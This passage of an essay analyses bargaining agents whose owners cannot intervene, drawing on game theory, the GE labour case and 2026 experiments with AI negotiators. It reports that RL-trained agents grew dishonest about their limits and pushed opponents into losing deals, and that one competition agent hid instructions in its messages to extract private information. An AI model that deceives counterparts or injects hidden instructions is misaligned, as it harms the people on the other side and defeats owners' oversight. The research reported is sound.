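Its author soon had doubts, and in a note dated 13 April gave the solution a 75% chance of working, because a party might accidentally imagine the other's commitment accurately enough to be swayed by it. On 16 April the author reported a "potentially fatal flaw". The plan depends on refusing to yield to a party that has made itself immovable. An exception for parties that did so without knowing about the exception seems harmless, because yielding to them rescues a deal and can't have encouraged them to commit. But if enough bargainers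 make this exception, parties that don't know about it will again benefit from making immovable demands.

A reader's comment answers this problem by treating refusal as punishment for the earlier decision to become immovable, even if the immovable party can no longer decide anything. With an uninterruptible agent, the refusal is directed at the owner who launched it. If owners hid their motives to qualify for the exception, counterparts would grow suspicious of every immovable agent and stop making exceptions. The author thought this might better explain why races end fairly, but had become less certain that they do. Only the graduated penalty remains from the original proposal, as a way to stop a small overlap from becoming a disaster.

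The exception would be hard to keep secret in a market where suppliers talk. After a few owners had benefited, later ones would know about it and so wouldn't qualify. The flaw matters more when the parties meet only once.

### What slows the race in ordinary commerce

Most business negotiations don't look like this, partly because the parties expect to deal with each other again. Kokotajlo accepts that when the stakes are low, reputation usually outweighs the gain from giving in. Even a consequentialist child won't hand over lunch money if doing so will invite more bullying. Salib and Goldstein (2026) make a related argument about humans and AIs. They propose giving AIs certain legal rights so that the two can make many small, mutually beneficial trades, and argue that the long-run value of these trades would make peace the better strategy for both.

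Repetition can also make a party more stubborn. Schelling noted that a negotiator can refuse to concede on the grounds that the other side would then expect concessions in all their later dealings. A firm with hundreds of suppliers can likewise argue that conceding to one would lead the others to expect concessions, but a supplier with one customer cannot. According to *Dignity and the Value of Rejecting*, a purely self-interested player in repeated ultimatum games does well to imitate people who refuse insulting offers on principle, but only if some such people exist.

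Having other possible trading partners more directly reduces the incentive to commit first. *Ultimatum Game* describes a town without such alternatives, where only one person is selling a used car and only one person is trying to buy it. If a second buyer were willing to pay a normal price, the first would gain nothing by committing to a very low one, however early, because he would lose the car to the second.

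Courts limit what a party can threaten. A supplier whose talks with a customer collapse can withhold his goods, but he can't burn down her warehouse without facing legal penalties. Kokotajlo observes that brutal threats and destructive fights among humans are most common under anarchy. Courts do much less to limit the threat to walk away, which uninterruptible bargaining agents mostly rely on. By enforcing contracts, courts may also help an owner bind herself.

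Some settings lack one or more of these protections. Two parties to a lawsuit can rely on a court, but neither can settle the case with somebody else. A firm that depends on a single manufacturer for a vital part also lacks an alternative partner, though it may expect to deal with that manufacturer again. In an online market where agents can return under new names, they may have many possible partners but little reputation to lose. Governments negotiating over advanced AI or the settlement of space, two cases DiGiovanni has in mind, would have few alternative partners and no court that could reliably compel them.

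## When does it pay to refuse to deal with such an agent?

Refusing to deal with an agent that cannot yield benefits the refuser if they can find a better deal elsewhere, if the refusal changes what others demand later, or if the refuser had visibly committed to refusing before the agent's owner chose a limit. Otherwise, the refuser loses whatever the final offer was worth, and it is too late to influence the owner, who has already given up control.

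### A market where some agents never yield

Whether refusing pays depends largely on having someone else to deal with. In a simple example, agents meet in pairs to divide a surplus of 1. Committed agents demand 0.8 and can't accept less. Flexible agents split the surplus equally with each other, and accept 0.2 from a committed agent because they would otherwise get nothing. Two committed agents who meet get nothing.

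If *p* is the share of agents that are committed, a committed agent averages 0.8(1 − *p*) and a flexible one averages 0.5(1 − *p*) + 0.2*p*, or 0.5 − 0.3*p*. While committed agents are rare, they earn close to 0.8 and flexible agents earn close to 0.5, so owners have a reason to switch to committed agents. Each switch makes it more likely that two committed agents will meet and fail to reach a deal, and the advantage disappears once 60% of agents are committed. At that point, 36% of meetings end without a deal, and both types average 0.32, compared with 0.5 if no agents were committed.

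Now suppose a flexible agent can walk away from a committed one and look for a new partner. Searching takes time, so the agent keeps only a fraction *δ* of the value of whatever it finds. Call the value of meeting a new partner *V*. With probability 1 − *p* the partner is flexible and the agent gets 0.5. With probability *p* the partner is committed, and the agent refuses again and keeps searching, which is worth *δV*. This gives *V* = 0.5(1 − *p*) + *pδV*, so refusing today is worth

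*δV* = 0.5*δ*(1 − *p*)/(1 − *pδ*).

When committed agents are rare, refusing is better than accepting 0.2 if *δ* is above 0.4. When 60% of agents are committed, the next partner will probably be no better than this one, so *δ* has to be above 0.625.

For values of *δ* in between, either pattern can last. If *δ* is 0.5, refusing is worth 0.25 when committed agents are rare. Flexible agents therefore refuse, committed agents earn nothing, and owners have no reason to send them. But if 60% of agents are already committed, refusing is worth only 0.14. Flexible agents accept 0.2, and committed agents keep their 60%. The outcome depends on how common committed agents were to begin with:

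| Value kept after finding a new partner (*δ*) | Flexible agents refuse if the committed share is below |
|---|---|
| 0.45 | 19% |
| 0.50 | 33% |
| 0.55 | 45% |
| 0.60 | 56% |

Two markets with the same search costs could therefore end up very differently. Acting early is also easier. With *δ* at 0.5, a market operator who acts when a fifth of agents are committed only has to keep that share below a third. One who waits until it reaches 60% has to cut it by almost half or make searching much easier.

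Sanktjohanser (2025), in *Optimally Stubborn*, finds a similar split in a model where stubborn bargainers choose their opening demand but can't concede afterwards. When such bargainers are common, the two sides either agree immediately or wait so long that little of the surplus is left. They agree at once if everyone asks for half, but they never agree if everyone asks for everything, and in that case nobody gains by being the only one to ask for less.

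The thresholds of 0.4 and 0.625 assume that a committed agent can't look for a new partner after a failed meeting. If it can, it loses less from a clash, and commitment becomes more attractive. With *δ* at 0.5, the committed share would then settle at 81% of the agents looking for a deal. With *δ* at 0.9, it would settle at 97%, and refusing would be worth 0.19, slightly less than the 0.2 on offer. Flexible agents could still keep committed ones out by refusing from the start, but making it easier for everyone to search would not drive committed agents out of a market they already dominated.

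Atakan and Ekmekci (2014), in *Bargaining and Reputation in Search Markets*, give another reason for doubting that easy exit is enough. In their model, firms and workers meet in pairs, and either side can return to the market to meet somebody else. Even a few inflexible bargainers can cause long delays and occasional breakdowns. According to a later summary by the economist Jack Fanning, neither side gives in immediately when returning to the market is quick, because if some bargainers did, the other side would rather leave for a chance of meeting one of them than concede.

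### What an outside option does to a stubborn demand

Even a poor outside option is useful if it beats what the stubborn side is offering. Abreu and Gul showed that when some bargainers are truly stubborn, flexible ones imitate them and deals come late. Compte and Jehiel (2002), in *On the Role of Outside Options in Bargaining with Obstinate Parties*, found that outside options can cancel this effect. If a flexible bargainer would rather leave than accept the stubborn demand, anyone who imitates a stubborn bargainer will lose the deal. Flexible bargainers therefore reveal themselves as soon as they can.

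Heggedal, Helland and Knutsen (2022), in *The Power of Outside Options in the Presence of Obstinate Types*, tested how the option to leave affects bargaining, using students in Norway and Denmark. Pairs took turns proposing how to divide a pie that shrank by 10% each round. In the games with robots, a player had a one-in-four chance of facing one, and the robots always demanded 70%. When players had no outside option, 45% of the humans' opening demands were also for 70%. When players could leave with a third of the pie, only 13% were. A third is less than a player would normally get from a flexible opponent, but more than the 30% a robot would leave them. The option didn't make bargaining more efficient overall, because players used it more often than the theory predicts.

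An uninterruptible agent isn't pretending to be stubborn, so a counterpart with an outside option can't get it to reveal a softer position. The option has to work before launch, by giving the owner a reason not to set a greedy limit. She may still launch an agent with a less greedy one. *Outside options, reputations, and the partial success of the Coase conjecture* (Fanning, 2021) suggests that Compte and Jehiel's result relies heavily on the absence of stubborn bargainers who make more generous offers. If a house seller has a second bidder at $13,000, a buyer who has bound himself to pay at most $12,500 will lose the house, but one who has bound himself to $13,100 will probably get it.

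The population example shows how far this limits the damage. Suppose again that only flexible agents can search, and that every committed agent demands the same share *d*. The committed fraction of the population then settles at 2*d* − 1, and each agent gets 2*d*(1 − *d*) on average. Flexible agents will accept 1 − *d* as long as it is at least *δ* times that average, so the highest demand that can last is 1/(2*δ*). If *δ* is 0.9, the highest lasting demand is about 0.56. At that demand, only 11% of agents would be committed and each agent would get 0.49 on average, almost as much as if nobody had committed.

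An outside option can also help the side that holds firm. Normally, a seller who is free to change her price has trouble keeping it high. A buyer who refuses it probably values the good less than the seller had hoped, so she lowers the price, and buyers who foresee this wait. Fanning describes a 2014 result by Board and Pycia in which outside options remove this problem. Buyers who dislike the opening price leave at once, so the seller has nobody left to offer a lower price to. She can therefore hold out as if she had committed to her price, without needing an uninterruptible agent.

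That result depends on the seller making all the offers. Fanning lets buyers make offers too, and adds a very small chance that either side is stubborn. Prices are then much lower. The seller can charge no more than the buyer's lowest possible outside option or half the buyer's lowest possible value, whichever is greater. But she can still gain when buyers' outside options improve. In one example, the buyer's value lies anywhere between 1 and 5. If the buyer's outside option improves from 0.5 to 1.25, the seller's expected revenue rises from 0.5 to about 0.78, because the higher price paid by the remaining buyers more than makes up for losing the others.

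It may also matter who can threaten to leave. *'Take it or Leave it' Offers* (Ozyurt, 2015) distinguishes a threat not to concede from a threat to walk out. If one side can walk out, the deal becomes efficient and bargaining power shifts towards whichever side can influence the deadline. A supplier who can credibly threaten to sell his stock elsewhere at noon is therefore in a better position than one who only insists on his price.

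### Refusing for the sake of later deals

A counterpart without an alternative may still refuse in order to get better terms in later deals. In the population example, the refuser gives up 0.2 now, but gains 0.3 in every later deal with the owner if the refusal persuades her to send a flexible agent in future. Ignoring any discount for delay, refusing is worthwhile if the chance of persuading her is more than two-thirds with one later deal, or more than about 7% with ten.

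*Gambling Reputation* (2013) models a long-lived bargainer who meets a series of one-time partners. The bargainer repeatedly refuses to deal and takes a wasteful outside option with an uncertain result, because this can build a reputation that makes later partners give in. But it can also damage that reputation, and the outcome becomes more wasteful as the bargainer becomes very patient. In this model, refusal is a way to extract more from others, not only a defence against exploitation.

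Building a reputation helps some parties more than others. Abreu and Pearce (2007), reviewing earlier work in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, note that a patient party facing many short-term opponents can get about as much as it could by committing itself. When both sides are equally patient, expectations about the future can easily outweigh reputation. A large retailer can therefore benefit from refusing to deal with an uninterruptible agent more easily than a small manufacturer that depends on that retailer.

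If an owner faces a different counterpart each time, a counterpart who refuses loses 0.2 and the benefit goes to later ones, so each would prefer that someone else refuse.

### Binding oneself to refuse

A counterpart that has no alternative deal and expects no future bargaining can try a commitment of its own, such as sending an agent that can't accept less than 0.4. This works only if the other side learns of it in time.

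*On the evolutionary stability of 'tough' bargaining behaviour* (2003) examines commitments to reject low offers in the ultimatum game. If proposers can't directly see that a responder is committed, such responders die out because they lose deals without getting better offers. In a second game, where both players make demands, tough bargaining survives and can waste almost the whole surplus. A counterpart who binds itself to refuse is therefore also competing to commit first, and its commitment carries the same risk as the one it is meant to counter.

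The counterpart can refuse only low offers, or it can refuse to deal with uninterruptible agents at all. A rule against low offers is easy to apply because it depends only on the offer, and it still lets the counterpart accept an equal split from an uninterruptible agent. A rule against all uninterruptible agents would rule out such deals, and the counterpart would need to know which agents are uninterruptible. The owner proves this about her own agent to make its threat credible, and counterparts can use the same proof to avoid the agent.

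### How refusal could spread

Agents might learn from experience when to refuse. An agent would have to refuse often enough to see what its next partners offer, and compare those offers with the ones it turned down. It would also help to know which counterparts were truly committed, since a bluffer may come back with a better offer. An agent that learns this way will find out whether it gains by looking for another partner, but it won't notice that its refusals have deterred owners it never meets. Owners may also be slow to respond to refusals. In the experiment by Heggedal and colleagues, players kept making greedy demands in later games even though their opponents routinely rejected them.

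A shared reputation system would let one counterpart learn from another's refusal. It would have to track owners rather than agents, and record each agent's limit and whether the owner could have changed it. A record showing only that a negotiation failed would be of little use, because the counterpart might have been stubborn, or the buyer and seller might have had nothing to gain from trading. Competitors who agreed to boycott an owner might break competition law.

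Selection among agent designs doesn't require any agent to learn, only that firms keep the designs that earn more and drop the others. Heifetz and Segev (2004), in *The evolutionary role of toughness in bargaining*, studied this process in a population whose members meet at random to bargain. Some members have a bias that makes them act as if a deal were worth less to them than it is. Their opponents can see the bias and adjust to it, and more successful biases become more common. For an important class of bargaining procedures, the population ends up moderately tough.

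*Market Design with Endogenous Preferences* (Heifetz, Segev and Talley, 2004) works through an example in which a seller's cost and a buyer's value can each lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Each names a price in secret, and they trade if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. Without biases, they trade 28% of the time and their combined gain averages 0.141. By the paper's formulas, if only the seller is biased and acts as if her cost were 0.1 higher, she gains about 5% more and the buyer gains 27% less. Selection favors toughness at every step and eventually gives both sides a bias of 0.1. They then trade 18% of the time and their combined gain averages 0.108, so each gains about 23% less than they would without biases.

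Toughness stops increasing at that point because a still tougher bargainer would lose too many trades. This holds only if firms count the trades they lose. In the population example, every deal that a committed agent closes is worth 0.8 to its owner, while a flexible agent's deals average 0.32 when 60% of agents are committed. A firm that judges its agents only by the terms of completed deals will prefer committed ones, no matter how many of their negotiations fail. It should compare the average over all negotiations, counting each failure as zero or as whatever the firm got elsewhere.

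A platform where agents trade could exclude uninterruptible agents on everyone's behalf, so that no single counterpart has to bear the loss from refusing to deal. The platform would need to check that an owner can still change her agent's limit, which is easier than checking that she can't. It could pause a practice negotiation, ask her to set a new limit, and see whether the agent follows it. This would show that she could intervene then, but not that she would in a real negotiation, or that she hasn't promised someone else not to. The platform would also have to decide how to treat ordinary fixed prices, which many shops use and which do little harm when customers can easily go to another shop.

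Paying traders to complete deals could backfire because, as Heifetz and colleagues show, a larger surplus makes toughness more rewarding. In their example, the best subsidy would be one sixth for each trader per completed trade if biases could not arise. Once biases adapt, the subsidy has to be twice as large, and the bias on each side rises from 0.1 to about 0.17. Limits on the bargains traders may make can reduce toughness, and so can weaker property rights, such as joint ownership of the thing for sale.

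### The General Electric case

Workers who depend on one employer often have no good alternative, and a strike is an expensive way to refuse. US labour law helps their unions somewhat by requiring both sides to bargain in good faith. The best-known test of how this duty applies to a party that can't back down involved General Electric (GE), which employed about 250,000 people in 1960.

After a damaging strike in 1946, GE adopted an approach later called Boulwareism, after its vice president Lemuel Boulware. The company researched what its employees wanted, prepared what it considered a fair and firm offer, and advertised that offer heavily to employees and the public. It said it would correct the offer if it had overlooked some fact, but would not change it merely because the union disagreed or threatened to strike.

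In the 1960 talks, the largest union at GE asked to move some of the money on offer into unemployment benefits, at no extra cost to the company. GE's chief negotiator replied that after telling employees the offer was final, "we would look ridiculous to change it at this late date". The union went on strike in early October and gave in about three weeks later, signing a short agreement before seeing the full wording of the contract.

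In 1964, the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that enforces the duty to bargain, ruled in *General Electric Company* that GE had shown bad faith in its overall approach and in three specific acts. The company had failed to provide information on time, tried to deal separately with local branches of the union, and presented an accident insurance plan as take it or leave it. A federal appeals court upheld the board's order in 1969 by two votes to one.

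Judge Kaufman (1969), in *National Labor Relations Board v. General Electric Company*, defined the overall violation narrowly, as combining take-it-or-leave-it bargaining with such widely publicised firmness that the employer is "himself unable to alter a position once taken". GE's publicity campaign had left it unable to respond to the union in this way. The court did not forbid employers to open with their best offer or to communicate with employees during negotiations, and it did not require them to haggle or make concessions.

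Kaufman also considered a case close to Schelling's messenger, in which an employer tells his negotiator not to budge and then leaves on a long holiday. He wrote that this employer is no different from one who stays and gives the same order every day. In Schelling's theory, the absence matters because it makes the order irreversible. Kaufman did not accept the absence as an excuse, because the employer had deliberately made himself unable to respond.

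The judges disagreed about how far this went. Judge Waterman, who agreed with Kaufman, thought a company could make a firm offer and stand by it, but could not advertise firmness itself as a policy. Doing so staked the company's pride and its reputation for truthfulness on never changing its mind. Judge Friendly agreed that GE had broken the law by withholding information and bargaining with local branches, but dissented on its overall conduct. He argued that a union that wins good terms from one employer, and announces that it will take no less from the others, is just as unable to change its position. Nobody had considered that illegal. He also thought GE had not really bound itself, because it had changed several terms during the talks, though Kaufman considered most of them minor.

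The ruling came nine years after the strike, too late to help the union in that negotiation. By then the unions had also strengthened their own position. The largest union formed a joint bargaining committee with seven others before the 1966 talks, according to VanHofwegen's summary of *General Electric Co. v. National Labor Relations Board*. Friendly wrote that a separate 1969 court decision in the resulting dispute had significantly strengthened that union's bargaining position.

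A house buyer or a parts supplier generally has no comparable duty to bargain, so the case doesn't make uninterruptible agents unlawful in ordinary commerce. An employer who sent one to negotiate with a union would be in a weaker legal position. The employer would gain from the agent only by telling the union that nobody could change the agent's offer, and that statement would be evidence of the inability to respond that the court condemned.

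## What do people and AI agents do when they meet an immovable negotiator?

People often turn down a final offer they consider unfair, even when refusing leaves them with nothing. AI agents seem more accommodating. In two sets of experiments from 2026, they reached a deal in nearly every negotiation, and in one set they conceded more when the researchers told them that the other side had little to lose by waiting.

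A direct test of uninterruptible agents would compare the deals reached by two AI agents that are identical, including their price limit, except that the owner can re-instruct only one of them during the talks. The researchers would tell the counterpart which agent they were facing. None of the experiments below did this. They varied other things, such as an agent's instructions, its training, its underlying model, or what each side knew, so they are only indirect evidence.

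These studies are also easy to misread, because most of them test a tough style of bargaining, while the theory of commitment is about an agent that can't give way at all. A tough agent can open with an extreme demand, refuse several offers, and still give way in the last round.

### People and final offers

When Schelling's messenger arrives, the counterpart is in much the same position as the responder in the ultimatum game, who can only accept the proposed split or leave both players with nothing. The rules allow no second offer, so the proposer really can't improve on the first. A responder who cared only about money would accept anything above zero, but responders often refuse offers they think are unfair.

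These refusals limit what an owner can gain by sending an immovable agent to bargain with people. Suppose the agent makes a final offer on how to split $10, and people always accept an even split. Offering $2 leaves the owner with $8 if the other person accepts, so it earns more on average than offering $5 only if fewer than 37.5% of people refuse. An accepted offer of $4 leaves the owner just $1 better off than an even split, so it earns less on average if more than about 17% refuse.

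People may be even less willing to accept poor offers from machines. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, cite two 2025 studies that suggest this. Dvorak and colleagues found that people raised the minimum they would accept when a language model made the offer. Borthakur and colleagues found that people refused disadvantageous offers from an AI system more often than those from a human, and reported more negative emotions after unfair ones.

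Niszczota and Antoniou studied whether people apply different social norms to machines. Their 2,658 participants each read about a game, without bargaining themselves, and rated how socially appropriate every possible decision in it would be. Participants could earn a bonus for matching the rating most others gave, which encouraged them to report what they thought the shared norm was, even if they disagreed with it.

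In the second of two experiments, 1,505 people in the United States rated how acceptable it was to refuse offers in an ultimatum game. They considered refusing a low offer about equally acceptable whether a person or a language model had made it, so a difference in norms doesn't explain why people are harsher on a machine's low offers. Refusing a generous offer, which gave the responder at least 60% of the total, was more acceptable if a model had made it, by 0.12 to 0.17 on a scale from −1 to 1.

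The same experiment also tested the opposite case, in which a language model rejects a person's offer on someone else's behalf. Participants rated these refusals much as they rated a human's. The researchers had expected disapproval, on the theory that people see machines as tools that should accept whatever they are offered. A counterpart might therefore not think worse of an owner for having an agent reject his offer instead of rejecting it herself.

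A negotiator who makes offers through a machine may lose some goodwill, though. In the first experiment, 1,153 people in Britain rated ways of dividing £10 when the recipient had no right to refuse. They rated an even split as most appropriate whether a person or a model chose it, but they rated the model's decision lower than the person's for eight of the eleven possible splits, including the even one.

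In the ultimatum game, the rules prevent the proposer from improving her offer, so the responder can't blame her for that. An owner who sends an uninterruptible agent has chosen to be unable to improve hers, and this difference could matter a great deal. A human counterpart might resent her choice and refuse more often, or he might accept more readily because he has nobody left to argue with.

Owners might also ask for less than the theory assumes. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* reports some findings that people who programmed an agent were fairer, and some findings to the contrary. If the greater fairness carries over to AI agents, fewer owners will set the extreme limits that make negotiations break down.

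### When the firmness might be a bluff

Someone who meets a stubborn AI agent usually has to guess whether its offer is final, whereas everyone in an ultimatum game knows that it is. Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015) studied this kind of doubt in *Bargaining and reputation: an experiment on bargaining in the presence of behavioural types*, using laboratory experiments based on Abreu and Gul's model. In that model, a few bargainers never move from a particular demand and the rest can imitate them. The experimenters introduced such obstinate bargainers themselves.

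In the experiment by Embrey and colleagues, some participants imitated obstinate bargainers, as the model predicts and as Heggedal and colleagues later found with their robots. Others opened by asking only for what an obstinate bargainer's demand would leave them. Overall, participants made aggressive demands more often and had longer conflicts than the theory predicts.

Both departures from the theory hurt an owner whose agent is immovable but who can't prove it. If bluffing is more common than the theory predicts, a firm demand is weaker evidence of a real limit, and if people hold out longer than predicted, the owner waits longer for a concession. The researchers consider the model most useful where the reason for the obstinate behaviour is well established. A price cap that the counterpart can inspect would qualify, but an agent's mere insistence on its price would not.

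### AI agents nearly always make a deal

Language models seem to agree more readily than people do. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), pairs of AI agents negotiated over cheap goods such as a bag of rice or a can of tuna. The seller's reservation price was always below the buyer's, so a deal was always possible. In each of up to six rounds, both agents simultaneously named a price and sent a message. They traded at the midpoint of the two prices as soon as the buyer's was at least as high as the seller's.

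The researchers tested five models, each bargaining against a copy of itself in 320 negotiations. Between 97.5% and 100% of negotiations ended in a deal, depending on the model and on what the agents knew. Agents like these would probably concede to an opponent that could not move past its limit, as long as that limit left them some gain. The experiment can't confirm this, because both agents were always free to concede and one of them may have done so just in time to reach a deal.

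In some negotiations, one agent knew both reservation prices while the other knew only its own and the range containing its opponent's. The uninformed agent did better with every model, getting 58% to 70% of the surplus as a buyer and 62% to 68% as a seller, although game theory predicts that the informed agent will take most of it. The uninformed agent set an ambitious price, and the informed agent moved towards it. Informed agents usually misled their opponents about their own reservation prices, but gained little by it.

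Schelling had argued that ignorance can help a negotiator, but for a different reason. In his example, a police officer who has already written the ticket benefits because the driver sees that pleading is useless. In the experiment by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, the informed agent had no such reason to give way. It could have held out for a price near its opponent's limit but didn't. Some AI counterparts will apparently concede to a confidently stated number with no commitment behind it, so an owner who faces them has less need of an agent she can't control.

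*When LLM Agents Negotiate* reports a larger experiment with a more complicated bargain. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer who knew whether demand for a product was high or low negotiated both a quantity and a payment with a seller who didn't know. They agreed 98.9% of the time, but they took almost three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical equilibrium, and lost between 21% and 34% of the possible gain to the delay.

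The weakest models in the experiment also accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of their negotiations. The middle tier did so in 0.6%, and the strongest never did. An agent with an unreasonable limit might therefore succeed against a weak model, which may agree to a price that is worse for its owner than no deal. A firm can prevent this by having ordinary software check the profit on a contract before its agent accepts.

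Matches between the three companies' leading models show that a tough opening demand can be far from a negotiator's real limit. Gemini 3 Pro typically claimed 82% to 92% of the surplus in its first offer. Against GPT-5.2, it ended with 54% as a buyer and 57% as a seller, and the two models always reached a deal. If Gemini had been unable to accept less than 82%, GPT-5.2 would have had to choose between 18% and nothing in each of those negotiations.

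Gemini's opening demands still had some effect, though how much depended on the opponent. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, which tended to reply with passive offers based on its costs, kept only 21% of the surplus when it sold to Gemini. When Google's models bargained against copies of themselves, the aggressive openings cancelled out and the two sides split the surplus about evenly. Two agents each committed to taking 82% of the surplus could not have reached a deal.

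### Agents that know the other side can wait

Patience had the strongest influence on the split in Liang and Xu's experiment. They gave each agent a discount factor, which is the fraction of a deal's value that remains after each round of delay. An agent with a factor of 0.9 keeps 81% of the value if the deal comes in the third round, while one with a factor of 0.4 keeps 16%. The second agent therefore loses much more by turning down an offer, so in theory it should settle for less. Both agents knew both factors from the start.

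In the matches between leading models, the buyer's share of the surplus changed as follows:

| Buyer's factor | Seller's factor | Buyer's share in theory | Buyer's share in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 91.4% | 80.6% |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 13.1% | 46.1% |

In the main experiment, patience accounted for 90% of the differences in the split that the experimental design could explain. The other 10% came from which agent made the first offer, how capable the model was, and whether demand was high or low.

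This is probably the best available hint of how AI agents would treat a commitment they fully believed. The agents had no reason to doubt the other side's discount factor, because it was part of the rules of the game, and they clearly took it into account. But when the seller was the patient one, it got only 54% of the surplus, not the 87% that the theory predicts.

The average shares fit two explanations for that shortfall, which have opposite implications for an owner considering whether to bind her agent. Patient sellers may have asked for too little or lowered their demands too soon, in which case a seller that could not lower its demand would have earned more. Or impatient buyers may have refused a poor share even though waiting hurt them, in which case a seller bound to 87% would often have ended up with nothing.

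Liang and Xu also tested what happens when an owner gives her agent a discount factor that differs from her own. She can choose her agent's patience because it is a number in the agent's instructions, whereas if she bargained in person she would have only her actual patience. They tried factors of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 for one side while keeping the other at 0.9, and calculated what the owner would have earned given her true cost of delay.

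A more patient agent did not always help its owner. When an owner with a true patience factor of 0.9 was selling, all nine models did best on average with the true figure. When she was buying, five of the nine did better if she understated her patience. One of the five, GPT-5-mini, earned her 234 more units of profit with a factor of 0.7 than with 0.9, a large difference in a game where contracts are worth a few hundred. When an owner with a true factor of 0.7 was selling, seven of the nine models did better if she exaggerated it to 0.9.

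Some of these gains may be luck, because the researchers picked the best setting for each model after seeing the results and ran only 15 negotiations for each combination of conditions. A more important limitation is that the other agent always took the patience figure at face value. In a real negotiation, a supplier would have good reason to doubt a figure that the buyer had typed in herself. The experiment also kept the other side's setting fixed, so it can't show what would happen if both owners exaggerated.

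### Telling an agent to be ruthless

The easiest way to make an agent firm is to instruct it to bargain hard. Anthropic has tested this twice with its own staff and found little benefit either time.

In Project Deal, Anthropic ran a week-long market in employees' belongings four times in parallel, once for real and three times as a simulation. Owners couldn't intervene in any of the runs, so the project can't show whether that made a difference. Claude read the participants' interviews to identify those who had asked for aggressive bargaining. Sellers in this group set asking prices about $26 higher than other sellers did, but their goods sold for only about $6 more. Buyers in this group paid 56 cents more than other buyers, a difference that could easily be chance.

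Anthropic concluded that the choice of model mattered much more than instructions. Buyers whose agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then its leading model, paid $2.45 less for the same item than those whose agents ran on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same one for $38. Participants didn't notice the disadvantage, and rated the two models' deals almost equally fair.

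The comparison with instructions is weaker than it looks. Going by Anthropic's reported statistics, the estimate for aggressive buyers has a margin of error of about $4 either way, so the experiment could have missed a saving of $3 per item from aggressive instructions, which is more than the better model saved buyers. Participants also chose their own instructions, whereas Anthropic assigned the models at random in two of the runs. Anthropic also notes that its finding is somewhat in tension with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, in which the way people prompted their agents affected the results.

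Sellers in Project Deal had also told Claude the lowest price they would take. This limit was a little like a commitment because sellers couldn't revise it once trading began, but it lacked at least one condition that makes a commitment work, which is visibility to the other side. Buyers saw a negotiable asking price and had no way to verify the seller's limit.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) was a more controlled sequel. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read, and sent an agent to trade for a book they would enjoy. According to Clubic's French news report *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, 201 people took part. Half the agents had instructions to be ruthless. The other half also had to try to make sure everybody went home with a book, and they accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often.

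Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön*, a Swedish report, says that ruthlessness added 0.02 points on a scale from 0 to 1, while running on Opus instead of Haiku added 0.12. Anthropic also repeated every trading session dozens of times with different models and instructions, and again found that the model mattered more than the instructions.

Because instructions varied by design, this is better evidence than Project Deal that telling an agent to be tough achieves little. Its weakness is that the score relied on Claude's ranking of the books. Anthropic found that agents and their owners ranked a pair of books in the same order 61% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. A ruthless agent was therefore often fighting for a book its owner didn't especially want. Anthropic attributed the market's shortcomings mainly to this lack of information about owners' preferences, and much less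 to how the agents traded.

A stubborn agent had little power in either market because its counterparts could deal with dozens of other traders instead. Two parties who can deal only with each other might respond differently to stubbornness.

NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?*, citing Financial Times reporting, says that Anthropic has since considered giving agents digitally signed documents that confirm the user's instructions and the rules the agent must follow. If such a document included a price limit, the agent could show it to the other side, but this would not prove that the user couldn't sign a new document with a different limit.

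The largest of these experiments was a competition at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), run by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues. Liang and Xu write that 286 people wrote prompts for agents that then held 182,812 negotiations with one another. The subjects included employment contracts and leases. Realtid, citing MIT's business school, reports that warm and empathetic agents consistently did better than cold and ruthless ones.

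Tactics other than warmth also worked. According to Clubic, one of the most effective agents hid instructions in its messages to make its opponents reveal private information. Vaccaro told the Financial Times that the tactics that work against an AI agent differ from those that work against a person. An immovable agent's ultimatum might likewise work on a language model but offend a human buyer.

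An agent can also hold a fixed price and be friendly, for example by politely explaining that it has no authority to go higher. When Liang and Xu repeated their main experiment with agents that exchanged only numbers, agreement fell slightly, from 98.9% to 96.4%, but each company's models kept their characteristic way of dividing the surplus. Much of what makes an agent hard or easy to bargain with is therefore in its offers. The competition's result is a reason to avoid rudeness, but it provides little evidence about whether a firm limit is profitable.

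### Training an agent to be tough

Training changes an agent's behaviour more than a line in its instructions does. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to bargain using reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat rewarded behaviour. The reward was the agent's share of the surplus, or zero if there was no deal, so training discouraged ending without one.

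Training only one side made that side much stronger. When the seller didn't know the buyer's limit, a trained buyer shifted the price in its own favour by 45% of the surplus. Trained sellers gained a similar amount. One trained seller pushed the average price above the buyer's limit, so its untrained opponents lost money on the deals. The trained agents also became less honest about their limits, even though honesty wasn't part of the reward.

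The researchers then trained a single model in both roles by having it bargain against itself. It learned to press hard, especially as a seller, instead of settling on an even split. It closed fewer deals than the untrained model, and the total gain fell by up to 14% of the available surplus. Any deal in this game realises the whole surplus, so this drop means up to 14 more failures in every hundred negotiations.

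The seller still gained overall. In one version where the seller didn't know the buyer's limit, the price in completed deals rose by 21% of the surplus. Counting failed negotiations, the seller's average gain rose by 15% of the surplus and the buyer's fell by 22%, so the two together were worse off. A firm that used such a model to sell would see better results and have no reason to retrain it.

The trained model's messages contained much the same bland pleasantries as the original's, but its prices moved past the point where the other side should have walked away. A firm that monitored only the messages would miss this change.

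These failures show that two AI agents can lose good deals through toughness alone, without either owner giving up any control. They don't confirm Ellingsen and Miettinen's prediction that talks will usually collapse when both sides can bind themselves reliably, because nobody in the experiment was bound. The trained agents could concede in any round, which may be why they failed far less often than that model predicts for committed bargainers.

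The evidence is narrow because the experiment used only one small model, trained with its step-by-step reasoning turned off, and the agents had no memory of earlier negotiations. A more capable model, or one that met the same opponents repeatedly, might learn that pressing too hard loses deals.

Training doesn't bind the owner either. Even a very stubborn agent is still steerable if she can replace it with a softer version during the talks.

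## When is a better deal worth the loss of control?

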